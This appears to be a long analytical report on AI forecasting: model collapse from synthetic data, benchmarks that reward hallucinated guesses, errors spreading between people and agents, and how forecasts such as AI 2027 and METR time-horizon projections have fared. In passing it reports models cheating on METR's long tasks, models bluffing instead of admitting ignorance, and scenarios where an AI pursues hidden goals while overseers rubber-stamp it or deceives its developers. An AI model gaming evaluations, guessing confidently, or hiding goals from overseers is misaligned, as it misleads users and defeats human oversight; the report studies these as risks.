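How many errors such a loop produces depends on how many new errors each one causes. If every 10 false statements lead to 5 more, which lead to 2.5 more, and so on, the total approaches 20. If every 10 lead to 11 more, the total grows without limit.

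Training on inaccurate output, tests that reward guessing, and people and other AI systems that repeat what they are told can all reinforce errors. The scenarios for 2030 mention all of these.

### Training on AI output

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train a successor, and repeated the process. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the models' error on real text rose at first but then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also produced text that the first never would have.

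A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a "model" consists only of an average and a variance, which measures spread. Draw 100 numbers from the real distribution, work out their average and variance, and treat those as the new model. Then draw 100 numbers from the new model and repeat. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the measured variance comes out 1% too small on average:

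expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/100)^t

After 100 generations, 37% (0.99^100) of the original variance is left. The average also drifts, and its expected squared error by then is 63% of the original variance, exactly equal to the variance lost.

Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to correct the bias. The average variance over many repetitions of the experiment then stays constant, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few of them. In a typical repetition it still falls to about 36%.

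The decline slows in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers in each generation, 100 generations would remove only 0.01% of the variance. Language models train on trillions of words, so sampling noise is unlikely to be their main problem. They also make systematic errors, which do not shrink as the sample grows.

The calculation assumes that each generation discards all earlier data, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic (model-generated) data accumulate alongside the real data. In the bell-curve example, the second generation would train on the 100 real numbers plus 100 synthetic ones, the third on those 200 plus another 100, and so on. In generation t, new numbers make up only 1/t of the pool, and the expected loss of variance in that generation is 1% divided by t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9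 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total loss stays below 1.7% however many generations follow.

The table applies the same arithmetic to two mixtures as well.

| Each generation trains on | Expected variance after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new synthetic numbers | 37% | 0% |
| 99 new synthetic numbers and 1 new real one | 68% | 66% |
| 90 new synthetic numbers and 10 new real ones | 95% | 95% |
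| All earlier data and 100 new synthetic numbers | 98% | 98% |

More recent work has reached similar conclusions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace real data. In its proof, the damage grows with the square of the number of generations because of an extra factor for compounding errors. The thesis recommends keeping some real data instead of using larger samples, and holds that even 1% real data changes the qualitative picture. The second row of the table illustrates what this could mean, with a third of the variance lost instead of all of it.

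*Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the research, describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as it gets more data. For example, suppose that one number in every 1,000 is synthetic and that the synthetic numbers are too high by 1 unit. The overall average is then too high by 0.001, and adding more data in the same proportion will not correct it. If the real numbers have a standard deviation of 1 unit, sampling error shrinks to the same size at a million numbers, and beyond that extra data hardly help. But an average that is off by 0.001 is accurate enough for most purposes, so a model that has "collapsed" in this sense may still be useful.

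Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one study, the error of a model that generates faces doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse.

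Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid several of the most catastrophic outcomes, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. A model can become worse at serving a minority group while its average score barely changes. Languages with few human-written web pages may be especially vulnerable, since they could soon have more AI text than human text.

Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect AI progress to stop before 2030. In the OECD's paths, Hobbs and colleagues treat it as one of several possible causes of a slowdown, which is about the right weight. They also include benefits from synthetic data on the accelerating path, where AI produces training data that teach other models to reason, and models may generate and verify their own data through "self-play".

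Synthetic data can help or harm a model, depending on whether the data can be checked. Suppose a model solves only 20% of a set of mathematics problems. If a computer checks the answers and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the next model learns from correct answers even though the first was usually wrong. The checker adds information that the model lacked, which nothing in the bell-curve example does. Developers have much less protection against errors in fields such as history or legal advice, where checking is slow or expensive.

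GO-Science mainly considers whether developers will have enough data, and says little about whether AI-generated text will degrade it. It expects data of known origin to become a source of economic and political power. In its Take-Off scenario, companies spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while doing tasks that AI still does poorly. Those recordings would also keep new human data in the training data.

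### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that developers teach models to guess by the way they grade them. Some errors are hard to avoid during the first stage of training. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training data, for instance, no pattern in other people's birthdays will help a model get it right. The model could still admit that it does not know. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only raise the score.

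Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it leaves the others blank, it scores 600. If it always guesses, it scores 640 and gives 360 false answers on average. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses, and will probably build the next model from it. Guessing can persist this way even if no false statements get into the training data.

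A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, then for a model with a probability p of being right:

expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p exceeds k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering is worthwhile above |
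|---|---|
| 0 | 0% confidence |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With the 3-point penalty, the model in the example still scores 600 if it abstains when unsure, but −440 if it guesses. The rule works only if a model can estimate reasonably well how likely its answers are to be right. It also doesn't suit every kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might fail, whereas a model should never make up a fact.

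Artificial Analysis introduced a test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a penalty for wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The table gives rates from September to early December 2026.

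| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The figure for Fable comes from two other results. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

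A high hallucination rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are false. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is a very small model and would be a poor choice for answering questions.

Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. A hypothetical cautious model with a hallucination rate of 4% might answer 50% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly. Fable beats it by 67 to 48 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, but the cautious model wins by 44 to 43 if the penalty is 3 points. Artificial Analysis deducts only 1 point, so even its test rewards a model for answering when it is 60% sure.

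Developers can reduce guessing without first making a model much more knowledgeable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy between the two measurements. Tests of longer work are also beginning to penalise invention. In the company's current test of legal agents, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

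In the 2030 scenarios, AI hallucinates less as it becomes more capable. Hobbs and colleagues write that hallucinations still make AI unreliable if progress stalls, but become occasional if it slows. On their two faster paths, AI answers expert-level questions accurately. In two of GO-Science's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, hallucinations are rare enough for people to trust AI. In a third, Take-Off, errors of any kind are "exceptionally rare".

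This is partly right. A model that knows more has fewer opportunities to guess, and Fable's 12% of wrong answers is a large improvement on the models of a year earlier. But hallucination rates among the leading models range from 4% to 59%, so greater capability alone evidently does not stop models from guessing. In 2030, a very capable AI could quite possibly still bluff when it doesn't know the answer. Neither the OECD nor GO-Science wrote a scenario about such an AI.

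### Errors that other people repeat

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless but has appeared in about 20 scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell et al., 2025) traced it to a 1950s paper whose scan joined words from two neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Persian probably produced it again decades later. When given a suitable passage, GPT-3 and some later models completed it with the phrase, but older models did not. The error predates modern AI, but it had passed from the web into the models. They could then supply it to new authors, though nobody knows how many of the papers got it that way.

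False discoveries could spread in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues describe an analysis of 43 chemical structures that a robotic system had synthesised and its developers had announced as new AI-driven discoveries. The analysis found that most were misidentified and that chemists already knew the rest, so none were new. If nobody had checked, a later materials-design model could have trained on 43 false successes.

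Sarma and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to write most of the prose of their RAND report between October and December 2025. They supplied outlines and direction, then corrected the drafts through dozens of exchanges with the models. The researchers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Some drafts also contained outdated facts or presented a source's claims as more certain than they were.

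RAND's team checked every citation against the original source. At the end, each of the four authors independently rechecked all the references, sometimes with the help of a language model. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share.

Repeated checking can fail when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose each of four reviewers misses one false citation in ten. If their misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four rely on the same AI tool and it causes every miss, one in ten gets through. The authors therefore took a sensible precaution by also using purely human checks.

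Checking that a paper exists is also easier than checking what it means. The published RAND report still wrongly describes Grace and colleagues' question about automating all occupations as requiring economic deployment. A person could easily have made this mistake, and the report doesn't show whether a model did. But a reader who trusts the summary may repeat the mistake, and so may the next model trained on the summary.

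AI agents also pass work to one another. If a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^100, or 37% again. A second agent that catches half the mistakes raises this to 61%. It will catch fewer if it comes from the same developer and has learned the same false facts. AI agents coordinate their work in all of GO-Science's scenarios and check each other's work in most of them. Failures cascade from agent to agent only in the Open Frontier scenario, where they can end with operators losing control of a system.

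### Trust, rubber stamps and missing loops

GO-Science pays more attention than the OECD to how false output affects people. In Slow Burn, fake media erodes trust and hostile states use AI agents to talk persuasively with voters. In Open Frontier, AI-generated content causes several international incidents. Most of this is deliberate deception, which has different causes from a model's accidental errors, but both make it harder to know which sources to trust.

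People also check AI less as it improves. In Transformation Economy, the managers who oversee AI agents overrule them less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. In Augmented Growth, workers depend on AI and lose some of their skills, which worries people most in high-stakes industries.

Less checking can cancel out the benefit of better AI. If a firm's AI makes a serious error in 10% of documents and reviewers catch 90% of those, 1% of documents go out with an error. If the AI improves until it errs in 2% of documents, but complacent reviewers catch only half of those, the result is still 1%. The total number of errors would rise if the firm also produced more documents, as most firms do in the Augmented Growth scenario. Errors are rare in that scenario, trust is fairly high and human skills are declining, but GO-Science does not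 consider whether the decline in skills could lead to more errors and less trust.

The Take-Off scenario comes closest to a self-reinforcing loop. The AI appears reliable, so people approve its decisions, and their approval gives it more freedom to pursue its hidden goals. GO-Science describes this loop but does not estimate how fast it would happen or identify what could stop it. Its six scores describe the state of the world in 2030, and its notes on how one factor affects another keep each scenario consistent. Neither the scores nor the notes show how a fall in trust in 2027 would change what people use, publish and train AI on in 2028.

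The OECD's scenarios have even less of a feedback loop, because the rate at which progress fades in the slowing scenario does not depend on how much of the web AI has written. The OECD does assign a number, though an arbitrary one, to the speed-up in its accelerating scenario. Both sets of scenarios mention self-reinforcing errors as a risk but do not model them.

The omission probably has little effect on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. AI companies choose their training data, and the work that drives AI research, mainly programming and experiments, is easier to check than most work. The omission matters more for forecasts of how useful AI will be to everyone else. Offices, courts and scientific journals have fewer ways to test what they receive, and their mistakes can circulate for years.

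## How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to check forecasts for 2030, but enough predictions for 2025 and 2026 have come due to compare them with events. Most of the best-known ones were too cautious.

### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd (2026) looked back over a year and a half of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He started with his own March 2025 article, which argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He then added forecasts he and others had made for LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also looked at a survey of AI researchers, the figures in *AI 2027* and the predictions of company leaders.

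| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
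| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the panel missed by even more. Overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. By spring 2026, they expected AI to master day-long software tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

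Two of Todd's five formal forecasts, both on benchmarks, were far too low. He counts the other three as within his stated ranges, but two of those, on time horizon and revenue, are for the end of 2026, so their results are provisional. The revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies, may prove too high. If it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to grow from $100 billion in July to $225 billion by the end of the year, a rate of about sevenfold a year.

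Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. At the start of 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points each period gives 12% after four more periods, while doubling each period gives 64%. Doubling can't continue near the top of the scale, but in 2025 many scores were still near the bottom.

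AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey run by the website AI Digest. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and their forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. But they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software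 faults, forecasting 88% when the best score was 81%.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect within six months happens in six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as they expected. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years. If the same ratio held for long forecasts, which nobody has tested, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

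### *AI 2027*, graded by its own authors

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the graders estimated how fast progress was relative to the scenario. They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

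| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Agents that impress in demonstrations but often bungle tasks | Mid-2025 | Broadly correct |

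The scenario's prediction for SWE-bench was one of its least accurate. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out and then rose by 2.5 points, a fifth of the predicted 13. Compute grew mostly as predicted, except that probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, which the graders consider less informative than what AI can do with it, so they averaged by category. The result for time horizons similarly depends on which projection is used for comparison. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had first published, which contained an error.

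Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment, raised the overall figure to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may be because the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, as well as older predictions about compute.

The August grading also found that the story's account of early 2026, in which AI automates coding, was accurate, but its account of mid-2026 was not. China had apparently not merged its AI projects or treated acquiring compute as an overriding priority. OpenAI and Anthropic could not secure their systems against their own AI agents, so the graders doubted that either had reached the level of security in the story. The biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey the graders chose showed no increase, though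 they wondered whether they had picked the wrong one.

A critique on the blog Second Thoughts noted that AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the whole scenario in *AI 2027*, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the *AI 2027* group's own estimate. Faster progress on benchmarks and data centre construction had raised the overall average and hidden this shortfall. Someone from the group replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, which is true but does not answer the point about research.

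In November, following METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the group, which is known for predicting very fast progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4% even in its most aggressive model-based forecast.

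The new grade is no more certain than METR's estimate. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. By Cotra's method, algorithms would then be improving 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is still slower than the 1.5 times in the story for early 2026.

*AI 2027* is useful because its predictions are specific enough to check. But most of those whose dates have passed extended existing trends. The more distinctive ones, such as a fully automated research team that deceives its developers, are for 2027.

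### Above all four OECD paths

Hobbs and colleagues gave each of the OECD's paths a time horizon for software tasks, so the paths can be tested against METR's measurements. GO-Science cites a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, which METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. That is already longer than the 4.6 hours the stalling path projects by 2030.

All four paths began from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in October 2025, with a first doubling of about seven months, so all four reached about 3.4 hours in February 2026. Starting them from GPT-5's release in August 2025 instead would raise that figure to 4.1 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was well above both figures, as was the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours.

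However, this comparison is unfair to the OECD because METR changed its task suite in between. GPT-5 scores 214 minutes on the new suite, and the paths should start from that figure.

| | Starting at 137 minutes | Starting at 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All four paths, February 2026 | 3.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Stalling path's ceiling | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Slowing path, June 2030 | 58 hours | 90 hours |
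| Continuing path, June 2030 | 585 hours | 913 hours |

With the higher start, 12 hours is still above the stalling path's ceiling, but the interval includes the ceiling. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly at the ceiling. The February result alone was therefore reasonable but far from conclusive evidence against a stall.

Errors in the human times are less of a problem. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which could cut a 12-hour horizon to about five hours. But such an error would change GPT-5's horizon by the same factor and lower the ceiling too. Fithian found a stretch of easy progress from 2 to 30 minutes, but that is also well below both models' horizons.

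The next result, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview released in April, was stronger. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives the figures in METR's data file as of October, lists a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the adjusted ceiling. The accelerating path would not have reached 17.4 hours until about January 2027.

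Measurements from 2026 can provide evidence against a stall that began in 2025, but they can hardly distinguish among the other three paths, so they do not establish that the accelerating path is right. The paths separate mainly in later years, and even the slowing path reaches 17.4 hours by about May 2027, only four months after the accelerating one. The measurements also cannot rule out a stall that starts next year from a much higher level.

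Mythos Preview's result is above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR does not trust its measurements because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating by the models also makes the results less reliable, and METR judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

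The stricter 80% standard gives a similar result, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes on the old suite, so one doubling would bring it to 52 minutes. Opus 4.6 scored about 70 minutes (interval 27 to 170 minutes), and Mythos Preview scored about 3.1 hours (interval 1.6 to 6.7 hours).

Results on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November support the same conclusion. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will pass the slowing path's adjusted 2030 figure by about February 2027. These numbers are less comparable with the OECD's than the earlier ones were, because the human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

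All of this concerns software, and GO-Science warns that the benchmark does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. An AI that can complete long software tasks could easily still need close supervision in a hospital or a law firm, as in the stalling path.

### Predictions that came too early

Some predictions expected progress too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year and that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He wrote that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jump. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than the fast scenario.

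Anthropic made one of the most specific company forecasts when it predicted that what it calls "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but thought it unlikely to come true and wished Anthropic had included intermediate milestones. The deadline has not quite passed. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step forward on tasks that are easy to check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

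Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

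The State of AI Report, an annual review, has one of the longest public forecasting records. It has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, each of which had about a year to come true. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

The forecasts in Todd's comparison look too cautious and those in the State of AI Report too bold, perhaps partly because they predict different kinds of things. Todd's comparison consists mostly of scores and amounts, which a forecaster can put too high or too low. The State of AI Report's forecasts are mostly of events, and a prediction that something will happen within a year can be wrong only by being too early.

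### One cause behind many misses

All seven forecasts in Todd's table were underestimates. The questions are closely related, because reinforcement learning made AI better at mathematics and programming, which raised the benchmark scores and probably generated much of the revenue. If each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of seven underestimates would be 1 in 128 if the questions were independent, and 1 in 2 if a single cause had decided all seven results.

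The questions aren't a random sample of what people wanted to know, either. Researchers choose benchmarks that are hard but measurable, and companies then compete to do well on them. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

Even a striking benchmark result may be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If people who expect AGI by 2030 had given AI a 40% chance of scoring above 90% on FrontierMath this year, and people who expect AGI decades later had given it a 10% chance, that score should raise an undecided person's confidence in the first view from 50% to 80%. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do this well on benchmarks and still trail people in many jobs for decades, so the score is hardly evidence against their view.

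It is hard to predict how well benchmark success carries over to ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports one such mistake. Its author had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long. The same post estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third of METR's, whereas Naam estimated a gap of a factor of 33 for OpenAI. Naam also estimated that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the company's internal horizon by a factor of 111. Because estimates of current capabilities differ so much, a good record on benchmarks is weak support for a predicted date for AGI.

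There is not yet general agreement on the outcome of any AGI forecast, despite Huang's and Brockman's announcements. The first serious test may come soon. Lifland and colleagues now expect that, sometime in 2027, a company would do better to rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team working without AI, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

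## How framing shapes the forecasts

An accurate forecast can still mislead people, because its authors chose which question to ask and which futures to consider. Critics of AGI forecasts object to these choices, and also question the forecasters' independence and how newspapers report the results.

### Asking when AGI will arrive

Sarma and colleagues think policymakers should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than asking when AGI will arrive. They also take seriously the objection that AGI is not a single threshold. AI can write code as well as an expert but fail at basic physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

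Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, has a similar complaint. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a *Guardian* story, he says that the term AGI made sense when AI could only play games such as chess and Go, but means less now that many systems are quite general.

Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still a coherent target, even though uneven abilities make progress hard to interpret. If AGI means doing every task at expert level, the definition works however unevenly abilities develop. Forecasters can also state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately.

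Dropping the date altogether would be a mistake. Suppose a government can either train its own AI inspectors, which takes five years, or hire contractors immediately at twice the cost. Training makes sense if AGI is ten years away, but not if it is two years away. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. Yet they write that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice for decision-makers. These views are hard to reconcile, since three years is long enough to pass a law and set up an agency.

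### The futures that scenario writers leave out

None of the five scenarios GO-Science produced in 2023 was largely favourable. After reading them, members of the public agreed that safety mattered more than capability. They might have thought so anyway, but the scenarios are unlikely to have made them less worried.

GO-Science did add a short description of a positive future, and it recommended "backcasting", in which a government chooses the future it wants and works backwards to find the steps towards it. This description is enough to start that exercise, but it gives planners much less to work with than the five full narratives.

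GO-Science describes the framing of its 2026 scenarios as "deliberately techno-political" and suggests that policymakers add their own material on job quality, loneliness, inequality and education. The scenarios do mention some of these subjects. In Slow Burn, for example, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and romance and become less motivated to form human relationships. But none of the six scores measures loneliness, so the set has no comparison scenario in which AI companions are equally good and young people are less isolated. A health department therefore can't use the set to find out what would make young people less isolated.

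GO-Science says in its defence that it designed the scenarios as a broad baseline for all departments, which can add the details they need. Each added factor would also at least double the number of combinations to check.

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They think another "AI winter", a long period with little progress, is plausible, and they list possible causes, including tighter credit, a shortage of compute and a public backlash. But they do not develop this scenario in detail.

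They argue that plans for demanding futures often work in easier ones too. This is true of an agency that can test new AI models quickly, which would be useful at any rate of progress. It is less true of large investments, because a government that had borrowed heavily to build data centres would be worse off in an AI winter than one that had not.

In *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that *AI 2027* offers only two endings: utopia, at least from an American perspective, or the death of everyone. He argues that the story gives AI's new powers to one side and neglects how everyone else could use AI to defend themselves. The AI Futures Project later published a scenario in which several superhuman AIs compete, but close competition between AI companies does not by itself give the public better defences.

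### Forecasts that change what happens

Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts could influence AI development, as Moore's law influenced the chip industry. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about computer chips, but the industry then built it into its plans, and each company worked to keep up because it expected its competitors to.

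Some online critics of *AI 2027* worry that it encourages a race. Its plot is largely about an American company trying to stay ahead of a Chinese one, so readers may conclude that what matters most is who builds superintelligence first. Vice President JD Vance says he has read it, according to Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, which calls it a "manifesto" with touches of a thriller. The Irish Examiner reports that Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China.

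This shows that the story had influential readers, but not that it changed American policy. The rivalry is older than the story, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the rapid development of AI itself caused two races, one between companies and one between superpowers. If that is right, forecasts have probably added only a little to a rivalry that would exist anyway, though nobody has measured how much.

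Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Their intentions don't show what effect it had, but they have since argued publicly against racing. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed that America should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

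People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in frontier AI development, partly because China could probably steal the method for training an automated AI researcher. An official who read the same warning might instead continue development in greater secrecy.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and 20% if governments do. If publishing this forecast raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 40%, the overall chance of superintelligence by 2029 falls from 56% to 44%.

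The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes its dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown did happen, nobody could check whether those dates would have been right.

### Interests and shared assumptions

AI companies benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress, which is a reason to examine their forecasts carefully. Redwood Research found it unclear how likely Anthropic considered its prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Some of the company's statements suggested a probability above 50%, while others sounded weaker. This makes it hard to judge afterwards how wrong the company was.

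Forecasters with an interest in the outcome can still be right. Company leaders also know about their companies' unreleased models, and in Todd's comparison their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

Companies can also influence the tests used to measure progress. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems were not told this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to the voting site LMArena was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released to the public.

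One complaint about *AI 2027* is that predictions of enormous power make a good pitch to investors. But Kokotajlo, who helped write it, is unlikely to have been trying to promote OpenAI, because he left the company over concerns about safety.

Shared social circles may matter more than money. Eli Lifland describes how his own forecasts changed in a history published by the AI Futures Project. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, and he allowed for the possibility that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He had forgotten exactly why he last moved it, from 2038, but thought it was partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned good arguments from them or simply conformed.

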